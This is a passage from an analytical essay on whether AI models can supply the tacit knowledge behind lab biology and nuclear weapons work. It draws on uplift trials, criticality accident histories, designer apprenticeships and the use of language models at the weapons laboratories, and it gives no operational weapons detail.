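AI makes a much larger difference in written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the AI model Beam, reports 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Beam was tested only on the other 107, so its score is little evidence of how well it would judge a photograph of a failed experiment.

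METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had access to o3 from the first day.

Novices also do better on written and computing tasks when they have AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with only the internet averaged 0.051 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and those with AI averaged 0.277. Across all the study's tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

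| What novices did | Internet only | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered practical virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
| Kept cells alive and growing | 55.3% | 68.8% | Hong and colleagues |
| Completed the core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | Hong and colleagues |

Different people did these tasks with different models, so the rows don't measure exactly how much of a model's help is lost between written tests and lab work, but there are good reasons to expect some loss. On a written test, a novice can copy the question into a model and copy the answer out, in which case the score measures the model more than the person. An expert has also already chosen which details to include in the question. In the lab, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details to mention, and then carry out the advice.

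The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has reported larger gains than Hong and colleagues, but mostly from written work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan if they used AI instead of the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute scored plans from one to ten and counted those below five as missing something essential. It tried some plans in a real laboratory to check the scores.

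The institute also wrote questions about common experimental problems. Experts scored 44 per cent, and the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher, at roughly 83 per cent. In mid-2025 a model first beat experts on questions with images, such as pictures of contaminated dishes. Other AI models graded the text answers, and the institute says it is still working on how to check such graders.

UK AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates, number of participants or results for a group without AI. Hong and colleagues found no link between AI use and success. Neither finding shows whether consulting a model more affects success, because participants decided for themselves how much to ask. Until UK AISI publishes its studies, they add little to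 the evidence on physical skill.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable physical trial with 2026 models by early November 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published that month, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. These tasks are closer than tidy exam questions to what a learner would show an adviser, but the test doesn't involve learners. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The gap between AI's usefulness on paper and at the bench may therefore not be limited to novices.

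### The argument over bioweapons

Scholars were arguing about tacit knowledge in biological weapons before any of these trials took place. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, thinks such knowledge is the main obstacle to making them. Kathleen Vogel, the other scholar most associated with this view, proposed a new way of assessing the threat in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* She also sat on the advisory board for Hong and colleagues' trial, so its advisers included someone who doubts how much instructions can convey.

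Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* draws partly on interviews with people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. It describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received detailed instructions and samples from the Russian institute that had designed a weapon. The plant's staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local site then took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi had predicted both that personal contact would be needed and that the copy would differ.

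The case is better evidence than most of the nuclear ones, because the plant had both the instructions and the material. But it doesn't show what kind of knowledge the visitors supplied. They may have given answers that they could have given by telephone if secrecy had allowed it. Some of the three years also went to dealing with conditions specific to the site, which the visitors could not have known about either.

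Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to treating tacit knowledge as a set of tips that a better tool could put into words. She accepts that such tips exist, which Collins calls relational knowledge. But she argues that individuals also have skills they don't know they have, that a team knows more than its members do separately, and that much of this is lost when the team breaks up. She also thinks that novices cannot tell when an AI model's instructions are wrong. Many participants in the DNA task went ahead with the wrong pieces, which supports this last point.

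The opposite view has support within RAND, where Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey published *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* in 2025. Revill and Jefferson take a position between the two in a paper that the University of Sussex archived in 2023. They consider tacit knowledge a neglected part of the problem but think information technology has partly eroded it.

The main question is how much of the knowledge novices lack can be put into words. In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gave the example of biologists who say that their cells look happy, a judgment they learn by experience and cannot explain. The novices in Boston had to make a similar judgment, and most of them learned to keep their cells healthy without a teacher. Knowledge that is hard to put into words may therefore still be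 easy to pick up from videos and practice.

She argues that a weapon has to pass through many stages, each needing different people, and that programmes fail at fitting the stages together. Participants all worked alone on separate tasks, so the trial did not test this claim and cannot show whether AI would help with the problem.

She also describes asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a particular weapon. He said at once that it would be easy, but when she had him go through the stages one by one, he kept thinking of things they would need to know, until he decided it was not so simple. Americans she interviewed reacted the same way. Forecasters made a similar mistake about the Boston trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30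 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Their predictions came to a success rate of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. They overestimated both groups of novices, but the AI group by much more.

### From the biology bench to nuclear fabrication

The estimate of 1.4 applies to novices doing standard biology in a well-stocked laboratory. AI might make more or less difference in making nuclear weapon parts, depending on how similar the working conditions are.

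The two fields differ most clearly in how much has been published. Universities teach the trial's techniques to many students, and anyone can read about them or watch them on video, but governments keep much of what people know about nuclear fabrication secret. The models gave wrong advice about joining DNA despite the enormous public literature on it, and they would probably be wrong more often about a subject with less. A government that has secret documents to give a model usually has some experienced people too.

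Biologists can also buy a great deal of skill. Companies sell kits with the ingredients measured out and will analyse a sample for a fee. Participants in the trial could send DNA samples to such a company and have the results within 24 hours. In nuclear work, nobody sells kits for tasks that only a few governments perform, and states restrict exports of much of the relevant equipment. The contrast is not absolute, since Kemp's history of centrifuges shows that ordinary industry has overtaken some capabilities that were once specialised. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a secret programme has to buy from many sources, and the pieces may not fit together. Solving that problem takes a kind of skill that the Boston novices did not need.

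Some biology experiments can be repeated many times at little cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments and robots carried them out. In six rounds over six months, the project tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein and cut the cost of making it by 40 per cent. An adviser with this many attempts can start with poor guesses and still do well. When each attempt uses up material that took months to produce, the adviser has to be right within far fewer attempts.

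Feedback in the trial was also quick and clear, since a participant could count living cells the same day. Some work in a nuclear programme gives equally prompt results. A machinist, for example, can measure a part as soon as it is finished. But most first-time programmes had to wait years for a full test to show whether the whole weapon worked.

The trial could overstate or understate how much AI would help a nuclear weapons programme, because such a programme's team would differ in size and training. The trial isolated novices from one another and from experts, whereas the early nuclear programmes employed hundreds or thousands of people, many of them trained scientists and engineers. Trained people are better at spotting bad advice and asking useful follow-up questions, so they might gain more from AI than the novices did, but they also have less to learn. A large team also has to coordinate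 its work, which depends on collective knowledge that no trial has measured.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises access to controlled material as the main difference between biological and nuclear weapons. She told Hear This Idea that biological weapons present one main barrier, knowledge, because the equipment has many civilian uses and anyone can buy it. Nuclear weapons present two, because a programme also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which requires expensive and distinctive technology. The trial supplied everything its participants needed, whereas a nuclear programme would still have to obtain this material, even with better advice at the workbench. The two barriers are not entirely separate, though, because producing the material also takes skill.

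Living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that experience with one organism often doesn't carry over to another. Nuclear programmes deal with only two main materials, neither of them alive. Instructions for working with a metal should therefore carry over better between sites than instructions for a cell culture, provided that somebody has written them down and the learner is allowed to read them. Even so, she cites 1990s research in which American weapons scientists estimated in interviews that a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a weapons physicist.

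## Criticality accidents and the sense of danger

A participant who guessed wrong in the Boston biology trial lost some samples and a few days, but a wrong guess in nuclear work can kill people. People in dangerous trades often say they can feel that something is wrong before they can explain why. If they develop that sense only by working beside others for years, a learner who relies on a conversational model may be hurt before developing it.

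A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction, in which atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. It gives off a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, usually without an explosion.

### Sixty accidents on record

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 60 accidents. Thirty-eight happened in experiments or research reactors, where people approach a chain reaction on purpose. The other 22 happened between 1953 and 1999 in plants that process nuclear material, where a chain reaction should never occur. Thirteen of the 22 were in Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. The plant accidents killed nine people, and three survivors lost limbs.

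The plants reported no accidents in their first decade. Around 1960, Russia and the United States each had about one a year, and after the mid-1960s the rate fell to about one every ten years. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that production had grown faster than attention to safety, and that managers then hired specialists and replaced dangerous equipment. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) lists no reported accident after 1999 and credits better standards, design and oversight, as well as "a healthy questioning attitude". Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from workers' judgment, because so many things changed at once.

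Human error was the main cause of all 22 plant accidents, and supervisors, senior managers or regulators shared responsibility for every one. Equipment failure played little or no part.

The earliest case, at the Mayak plant in Russia in 1953, shows how this can happen. Two operators moved material into a container that the log listed as empty. Somebody had already put material in it without recording the transfer, and staff were ignoring written limits on how they could use the containers. One operator noticed that the container had become hot. Neither man had any training in this hazard, so they did not realise what had happened, told nobody and finished their shift. Two days later one of them fell ill. He lost both legs and died 35 years after the accident.

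McLaughlin and colleagues admit that drawing lessons from such cases was subjective, because the original reports seldom recorded what operators were thinking. Their review is therefore much better evidence of what people did than of what they sensed.

### Two experts at Los Alamos

In *Criticality Safety*, a talk drawing on nearly seventy years in the field, Malenfant stresses that Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin were experienced researchers who understood the danger and had done the same work before.

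On the night of 21 August 1945, Daghlian was at Los Alamos finishing an experiment from earlier that day, alone except for a security guard who had no part in the work. He was testing how close a piece of plutonium was to a chain reaction. His instruments showed that the next step would go too far. He understood this, but he dropped the block he was holding as he drew back his hand. He died 28 days later.

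Nine months later, Slotin was working with the same piece of plutonium. He had wanted to return to teaching, but according to the National Park Service's *Slotin Building*, he had to stay and train his replacements because so few experienced people were left. The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi had warned him he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on. On 21 May 1946, with seven other people in the room, Slotin was using a screwdriver to keep two parts of the apparatus apart when it slipped. He separated the parts at once, which protected the others from a higher dose, but he died nine days later.

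Malenfant quotes a memo that Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room, wrote a week after the accident. Schreiber thought Slotin had nominally followed the existing rules, since enough observers were present and had agreed to what he was doing by keeping silent. But he also thought that Slotin had worked too fast and that nobody had rehearsed the procedure without the plutonium.

Schreiber did not think new rules would prevent another accident. He wanted several people to see each plan in advance, any of whom could veto it, and observers whose job was to stop anything that looked dangerous. He also recommended moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous.

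Schreiber was writing about a dying colleague and had been one of the silent observers himself, so he had reasons to say that Slotin had kept to the rules. His criticisms are more convincing because they also reflect badly on the observers, including him.

His advice about nervousness suggests that a sense of danger does not simply grow with experience. Malenfant calls safety "a result of experience", and experience does teach people which signs matter, but a risky method also becomes less frightening each time it works. Slotin had probably lost some of the fear his trainees still had, and they may have taken his calm as a sign that the method was safe.

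Los Alamos introduced stricter procedures only after Slotin's death, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice*. Experimenters then worked by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away. The laboratory had seven more accidents in its experiments between 1951 and 1962, but none killed anyone. In a foreword to the review, Hugh Paxton recalls that in an early one the person at the controls cried "a disaster!", although nobody was hurt. Skilled people still made mistakes, but distance now let them survive and learn from them.

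### The shortcut at Tokaimura

In September 1999, three workers at a small fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing fuel for an experimental reactor. Their company, JCO, mostly handled uranium that was much less likely to start a chain reaction, and had not made this kind of fuel for about three years. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Review of the Tokai-mura Criticality Accident* (2000), two of the workers had never run the process, and the third had only a few months' experience.

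To save time, the workers put the material in a tank that was easier to use than the proper equipment, though the approved procedure did not allow it for this step. The resulting chain reaction continued on and off for about 20 hours, and two of the three men died. The authorities told about 310,000 people in the area to stay indoors.

Years before the workers took this shortcut, JCO had begun to depart from the procedure the government had approved. It later wrote its own version, which its manufacturing and quality departments approved but its safety department never reviewed. Company spokesmen told reporters that they had not shown it to the regulator because they knew the regulator would reject it. The workers then departed from that version too. JCO had recently laid off about a third of its staff and was under pressure to deliver the order on time.

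The workers were also following a habit from safer work. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, they had done much the same thing many times with the plant's ordinary uranium and did not understand why the new material was different. Nuclear Engineering International's *Taking toll at Tokai Mura* adds that one of them reportedly did not know what "criticality" meant.

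The Nuclear Regulatory Commission thinks the JCO accident would probably not have happened if the workers had known that certain actions could start a chain reaction. The knowledge they lacked was explicit. The hazard had been described in print for decades, and an instructor could have explained it in an afternoon, but JCO had not taught it to them.

But the company's managers and the regulator did not believe an accident was possible either. The regulator's safety review had found "no possibility" of one through malfunction or other failures, so the plant did not need a proper alarm. The regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992. When the reaction began, there was some initial confusion about what was happening. Better-informed workers might have refused the shortcut, but they would have had to disagree with both their managers and the regulator.

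### The safety specialists who left

In August 2011, technicians at Los Alamos placed several plutonium rods side by side to photograph them, hoping to please their bosses. *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), an investigation by the non-profit newsroom the Center for Public Integrity, reports that the technician who arranged the rods ignored a sign warning against putting too much material in the workspace. The technician also did not have permission to use that workspace.

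A supervisor came back from lunch, saw the danger and told a technician to move the rods apart. She was right about the danger, but the rules called for everybody to leave, because reaching in could have made a chain reaction more likely. Don Nichols, then the senior safety official at the NNSA, said the right response is "the opposite of what you want to do". A more senior manager let other people in the room carry on working. Doug Bowen, the laboratory's leading criticality specialist, learned of the incident about 90 minutes later.

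Bowen says that 12 of the laboratory's 14 criticality safety staff left within about a year and a half. He blames managers who put production first, and says one of them told him the laboratory did not need a criticality safety programme. In 2013 the laboratory stopped its plutonium work to retrain people. It expected a short pause, but parts of the building stayed closed for nearly four years. By early 2017 Los Alamos needed 27 fully qualified criticality engineers and had 10, according to an official report cited by the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

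Bowen led the team that broke up, so he is not a neutral witness. Bryan (2017) reported in *Scrutiny intensifies over safety at US nuclear weapons lab* that the laboratory rejected the criticism in a memo to its employees. According to the Arms Control Association's *Safety at Nuclear Sites Scrutinized*, the NNSA pointed out that it had withheld more than $82 million from its contractors between 2013 and 2016 over safety and operational problems. The word "near-disaster" may also overstate how close the rods came to a chain reaction, which would have required more material.

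Sources besides Bowen also support the case for a wider problem. In April 2012 a group of government experts recorded that the specialists had lost trust in their managers. In July 2013 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2013), an independent federal body, told the Energy Secretary that some of the laboratory's failings were "long standing". According to the Los Alamos Study Group, the board also counted 15 breaches of criticality rules in the first half of 2013, about as many as in each of the two previous full years. The increase may be partly due to people looking harder.

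After the specialists left, the laboratory still had its written standards, but it no longer had enough people who could apply them to a new job and persuade managers to listen. It could not replace such people quickly.

### Whether these accidents show that novices lack judgment

The full record of criticality accidents does not support a simple contrast between novices and experts, although Tokaimura looks like a case of novices without judgment. McLaughlin and colleagues note that people who run critical experiments are usually experts in the physics, while plant operators usually are not. Yet experiments and research reactors account for 38 of the 60 accidents. Subtracting the nine deaths in processing plants from the Center for Public Integrity's total of 21 leaves 12 deaths in experiments and research reactors.

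This does not mean experts are more dangerous than novices. The experts took on riskier work, and nobody has counted how many hours either group worked without an accident. Accident reports also leave out the times when an experienced person noticed something odd and stopped. If a sense of danger mostly prevents accidents, accident reviews will miss most of the evidence for it.

Expertise did help once something had gone wrong. Slotin knew immediately what had happened and what to do, whereas the Mayak operators carried on with their shift. But experienced people cannot feel radiation either. After an accident at an American plant in 1964, the superintendent and a supervisor went back inside to make the equipment safe and were exposed to a second burst, which they realised only when somebody estimated their doses.

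What people call a sense of danger in this work therefore consists of knowing what could go wrong and watching for changes in conditions, rather than a trained touch like a surgeon's feel for a thread. That should make it easier to explain than most physical skills, although an explanation does not ensure that anyone will act on it.

### Rules, attention and the power to stop

A furniture workshop has a similar hazard on a smaller scale. Rags soaked in linseed oil can heat up and catch fire by themselves, so the workshop's rule is to spread them out to dry. An apprentice can learn the rule in a minute. It is harder to notice that today's job has produced far more rags than usual and that somebody has left them in a heap, and harder still to tell the owner to stop work an hour before a delivery.

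A conversational adviser could help most with teaching the rule. It could explain the reason for the rule, answer questions that an apprentice would be embarrassed to ask, and repeat the explanation to every new worker. McLaughlin and colleagues want operators to understand the basis of their procedures, and this kind of teaching would have given the workers at Tokaimura the understanding they lacked. But the adviser would need the right rules, because if JCO had given it the company's unapproved procedure, it might have explained the shortcut just as clearly.

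It could also catch some clerical mistakes. At Mayak in 1965, an operator telephoned the laboratory for a missing test result for batch 1726 and was given the figure for batch 1826, which was far too low. The error led to an accident. Software that compared the two batch numbers would have caught the mistake, and it would not have needed to hold a conversation.

It is less clear whether an AI adviser could help workers notice that something has changed. It could ask before each job what was different from last time, however routine the work had become. In 1999, that question might have led the Tokaimura workers to mention the unusual fuel. At Mayak in 1953, the operators would have answered that nothing was different, because the important change was not in the log and they could not see it.

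False alarms are a bigger problem when the danger is rare than when a model is correcting a beginner's work. If one shift in 1,000 is dangerous, an adviser that detects nine out of ten dangerous shifts but raises the alarm on 5 per cent of safe ones will give about 55 false warnings for every true one. After dozens of false alarms, workers may dismiss a real one, a risk similar to Schreiber's fear that people would stop being nervous.

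An organisation decides who has the power to stop work. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend giving it to operators, and Schreiber wanted to give it to observers. Managers could require work to halt whenever an AI adviser objects, but they could also switch the adviser off or change its instructions when it became inconvenient. The adviser might still help a junior worker put a worry into words or find the rule that supports it. Slotin's observers presumably had the words already, but speaking up would have meant interrupting the most experienced person in the room.

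Human specialists can also leave. According to the Center for Public Integrity, officials in Washington noticed the departures from Los Alamos and concluded that the laboratory was not protecting its workers. If managers ignored a model, it would keep answering questions, and nobody outside would see that anything was wrong.

### Confidence without competence

An adviser that explains rules well may also make people too confident. The experienced programmers who used AI in their own trade thought it had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In the Boston trial, many novices went ahead with the wrong pieces of DNA after consulting models. But mistakes in these studies endangered nobody, and people in hazardous work might check advice more carefully.

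The accident record gives limited reason to expect that. Workers in past accidents acted on wrong information because it came from a source they normally trusted. The Mayak operators relied on a log in 1953, and their colleague relied on a telephone call in 1965. JCO's managers had a regulator's assurance that an accident could not happen. A fluent model could be another such source, and a beginner would have even less basis for doubting it, because a mistaken explanation may sound as clear as a correct one.

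The Boston novices came to think less of the models' help as the weeks went by, perhaps because they could see from dead cells when something had failed. But in work where accidents are rare, the consequences of bad advice may not appear for years. JCO's departures from the approved procedure saved time and did no visible harm until 1999. A worker whose adviser had recommended the same shortcut would have seen it succeed repeatedly and trusted the adviser more each time.

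## Judgment shared among weapons designers

Weapons designers can come to trust a flawed design because the flaw can stay hidden as long as nobody explodes the weapon. They cannot wait for their mistakes to show, so they depend on the judgment of colleagues who have seen more weapons tested. If that judgment belongs to the group and not to any one member, it is collective tacit knowledge, which Collins thinks nobody can yet make explicit.

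*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) contains the fullest testimony, drawn from interviews with designers. They described judgment as a feel for what will work, which parts of a code they can trust, and how age or chance variations in production might affect a weapon.

When a part got a nick or a scratch at a production plant, the plant sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer judged whether the damage mattered. Scrapping or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled about 150 to 200 of these questions a month for each weapon system.

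### Five years to become useful

The designers said that a newcomer with the right physics background needs "five years to become useful" and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought there were only about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. By either count, the group was small enough for most of its members to know each other's records.

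Newcomers learned by working with senior designers, in what MacKenzie and Spinardi call essentially an apprenticeship. They took their simulation results to people with experience of tests, who told them whether to believe the results. Other designers also reviewed every design intensively before production, and they could be harsh. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist studying Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the testing schedule, and that he had seen men in tears at the reaction to their ideas.

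A young designer in such a review could presumably learn from other people's proposals as well as his own, by noticing which objections ended the discussion and which the senior people dismissed. In her anthropology dissertation, *Ways of Knowing About Weapons*, McNamara argues that novices learn the work by taking part in the community's activities, from security training to design, and that they pick up its moral, social and political ways of thinking about weapons along with the technical ones.

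One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because "It's too dynamic." The designer may have meant that the knowledge changed faster than anyone could revise a book, but a model could keep up if somebody kept giving it new documents. Or the designer may have meant that too much depended on the particular case, but a model can at least answer about one case at a time. The textbook's failure is therefore weak evidence that a conversation would fail too. It is also only one person's failure, and outsiders cannot read the draft to see what was missing.

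### Witnesses with a stake in testing

The designers had reasons to emphasise knowledge that nobody could write down. Some of their testimony was part of a long struggle to prevent a ban on testing, and if judgment depends on tests, a ban would destroy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves, and add that the designers may have been an elite group justifying its occupation when it was under threat.

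They reply that both the testimony and the history of other countries' programmes support the argument. They also narrow the claim. American designers worked mainly on highly sophisticated weapons, whose performance can be very sensitive to small changes, and everyone involved concedes that these weapons need experienced judgment.

The narrower claim is convincing, but the history gives little support for it because the history cannot isolate the effect of lacking designer judgment. The history is better evidence that tacit knowledge of some kind mattered.

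Another way to allow for the designers' interests is to look for equally expert people who wanted something different. In May 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary called the laboratory directors to Washington to explain why they needed more tests. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, she surprised them by also inviting three leading physicists who favoured a test ban. One of them, Ray Kidder, was from Livermore itself. The fifteen tests then under discussion never took place.

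People with similar knowledge disagreed about how much the work depended on testing. In a later chapter, *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, Spinardi (1998) argues that the content and importance of this tacit knowledge are always open to debate, and that the sides in the debate follow social interests. The judgment may still be real, but this means an outsider cannot measure it by asking the people who claim to have it.

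The estimates of training time seem more reliable, because designers have continued to give them since the argument over the test ban ended. In *The knowledge issue* (2026), a special issue of Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, the physicist Leslie Sherrill says that in weapons design physics "it takes 5 to 10 years to become truly productive". Designers gave almost the same estimate in the 1980s. The laboratory still has an interest in the figure, which helps justify spending on training and on keeping experienced staff, but the figure is no longer an argument for testing.

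### From apprenticeship to coursework

Gusterson (2005) divides the history of weapons design into three periods, which he calls charismatic, routine and virtual, though he admits that the scheme is almost contrived. In the virtual period, after nuclear testing ended, training became longer and more formal, and the laboratories wrote down more of their knowledge.

By 2005 the weapons laboratories had few veteran designers left. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* quotes Linton Brooks, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, as saying that year that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service "could all be carried in one bus". Most of them could retire the next day. The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* describes the alarm over one expert whose memory was so good that he had never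 written down much of what he knew. His colleagues began to videotape him and everyone else who was about to leave.

Over eight years, a team at Los Alamos has made more than 100 videos of employees explaining their work, and the recording is now permanent. Ron Cosimi, a retired test director, says in the magazine that the laboratory needs it because knowledge in his day passed "from one brain to another", and some of it disappeared when testing stopped.

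Los Alamos also runs a three-year course called TITANS, often described as a graduate programme in nuclear weapons. Ten to 15 of the laboratory's staff spend up to 20 hours a week on it. A student who studied 20 hours a week for 48 weeks a year would put in 2,880 hours over the three years. Some of what the course teaches may once have passed for judgment because nobody had organised it into lessons, in which case part of designers' judgment was always relational knowledge.

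But formal teaching does not seem to have shortened the apprenticeship. Perhaps the lessons leave out what takes longest to learn. Or they may help a great deal, while the rest takes longer to learn because designers can no longer learn from tests. The two estimates are too rough, and too far apart in time, to settle the question.

Getting information to people faster saves much less than ten years. Los Alamos built an online collection of reading and exercises for staff working on the W93, the first new American warhead in nearly 30 years, and estimates that it saves each person 55 hours of searching. That is about half of one per cent of the 10,000 hours in five years of work, at 2,000 hours a year. The comparison is a little unfair because the collection is only an introduction for new team members, but it suggests that finding documents takes up a small part of the time a designer spends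 learning.

### What holds the specialties together

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued in 2007 that MacKenzie and Spinardi had looked for tacit knowledge in too few people. Designers hold only part of it, because it is spread over many specialties, none of which can do the others' work. These specialties work together through transactional knowledge, his term for knowing how to settle technical questions between groups with different skills. He described engineers and designers who had to relearn how to compromise with one another.

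Architects and acousticians have to negotiate when they plan a concert hall. The architect wants a wide room with good views, while the acoustician wants a narrow one. Even if both are excellent at their jobs, the hall can turn out badly if neither knows how strongly the other will insist on a particular wall. People who have built several halls together know which demands are firm and which are negotiable.

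MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence partly supports Sims. When a part was scratched, the plant's machinists depended on a designer's opinion, but the designers depended on the plants just as much. According to one document they quote, the paperwork "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication" and production workers learn to bridge the gaps. The two sociologists knew about these workers but mainly feared losing designers.

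If Sims is right, weapons knowledge could decay even if every specialty kept its own skills, because the groups could forget how to deal with each other. An employer who filmed each expert separately might miss this loss. But the engineers and designers he describes did relearn how to compromise, apparently without an earlier generation teaching them every step. This is a single account by someone employed in the weapons complex, so it cannot show how long such relearning usually takes.

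A conversational model could help with part of this by explaining to the acoustician why the architect cares about the wall, and by answering questions that neither wants to ask the other. This is interactional expertise, and models already have a good deal of it in fields that publish. But a compromise also requires each side to give something up, and a model cannot make concessions on the architect's behalf. It might predict which concessions the architect would accept if it had records of earlier negotiations, but people seldom keep those, since meeting minutes usually record the decision but not the bargaining.

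### Language models inside the laboratories

The American weapons laboratories have been adopting language models since at least 2024. That May, Sandia became the first site in the nuclear weapons complex to offer its employees such a tool, SandiaAI Chat, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2025). Employees could use it for sensitive but unclassified questions.

In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer that had moved to a classified network earlier in the year. Researchers at the other weapons laboratories share the machine. NNSA (2025) said the purpose was to speed up national security research. Most of the laboratories' use of these models may not concern weapons, since Los Alamos mentions hundreds of applications across the wider group of national laboratories, including work on energy.

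OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes the nuclear part of the partnership as work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons. It promises "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. These statements of intent come from the company that supplies the model, so they are little evidence of what laboratory staff actually ask it.

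A model running on a classified network can draw on the documents stored there only if the laboratory trains it on them or lets it search them. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes the laboratories' data as valuable training material and says that all three weapons laboratories have begun using AI systems in their research.

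Los Alamos has described Terrier, a chat program that lets researchers search more than two million documents on the classified network, including records from Rocky Flats. Its developers began by interviewing weapons experts about the main concepts in their field and how they relate. They calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of documents. Language models now summarise the documents and pick out keywords, which experts can review.

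Terrier answers a question with results from the relevant documents instead of a general reply written by the model. The researcher can ask follow-up questions but still has to decide what the documents mean and whether to believe them. So Terrier should be most useful for relational knowledge that someone recorded but others forgot. The laboratory does not claim that Terrier has a designer's judgment, and its article does not estimate how much time Terrier saves.

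The program also has to withhold documents from anyone without a need to know, so a new designer and a division leader could ask the same question and get different results. Senior designers' judgment probably depends partly on having seen many projects, and a search tool that respects these limits cannot give a newcomer the same breadth.

### An outsider with a public model

Somebody outside the laboratories who consults a public model is in a very different position.

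| | Laboratory designer with an internal tool | Outsider with a public model |
|---|---|---|
| Sources the tool can use | Published work and archived reports the designer may see | Published work |
| Who can recognise bad advice | Senior designers and reviewers | Colleagues who are also new to the work |
| What the advice adds to | Years of training | General scientific training at best |

A public model's training data includes a good deal of writing about designer judgment, including the sociologists' interviews, so the model can describe that judgment well. The data does not include the rejected proposals, the reviewers' reasons or the test results from which designers say they learned. The model could therefore discuss the work with a designer but would be unlikely to improve it.

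For an outsider, the lack of reviewers may matter more than the lack of documents. A young designer misled by an internal tool still has to take the result to people who have seen similar mistakes. An outsider could ask a second model to check the first, but both will have learned from much the same published text and may share its errors. In the machining tests, models that reviewed their own plans did not improve them.

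The Nth Country Experiment suggests, though, that the outsider might need less judgment if the aim was a weapon much simpler than those American designers work on. A shortage of collective judgment is therefore a weaker barrier to starting a weapons programme than to maintaining an advanced arsenal.

### AI agents and research judgment

Nobody outside the laboratories can test whether a model has a weapons designer's judgment. AI research also requires judging which experiments are worth running and when to distrust a result, and it is easier to study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave research questions from unpublished papers to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with another company's model on one of the papers had a similar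 result.

The weapons designers described a similar division. The agents could carry out the work but lacked acceptable judgment about what the work should be or what it showed. AI research should be a favourable field for them, because researchers publish a great deal, including their code, and most experiments give results within hours or days. If models fall short there, they would probably do worse in a secret field with few and expensive tests.

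But there were only two cases, and the judges had worked on the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred answers that looked like their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi's designers had gone through the same kind of selection, since senior people decided which of a newcomer's ideas were good. An agent that found a sound but unfamiliar approach could fail either review.

Models have done better where judgment means choosing a sensible starting point, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did with the settings for a neural network. That task had a fixed list of options and a final score, whereas the authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide whether a whole piece of research was good. Models may acquire the narrow sort of judgment well before the broad sort.

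### Learning to judge and having the standing to

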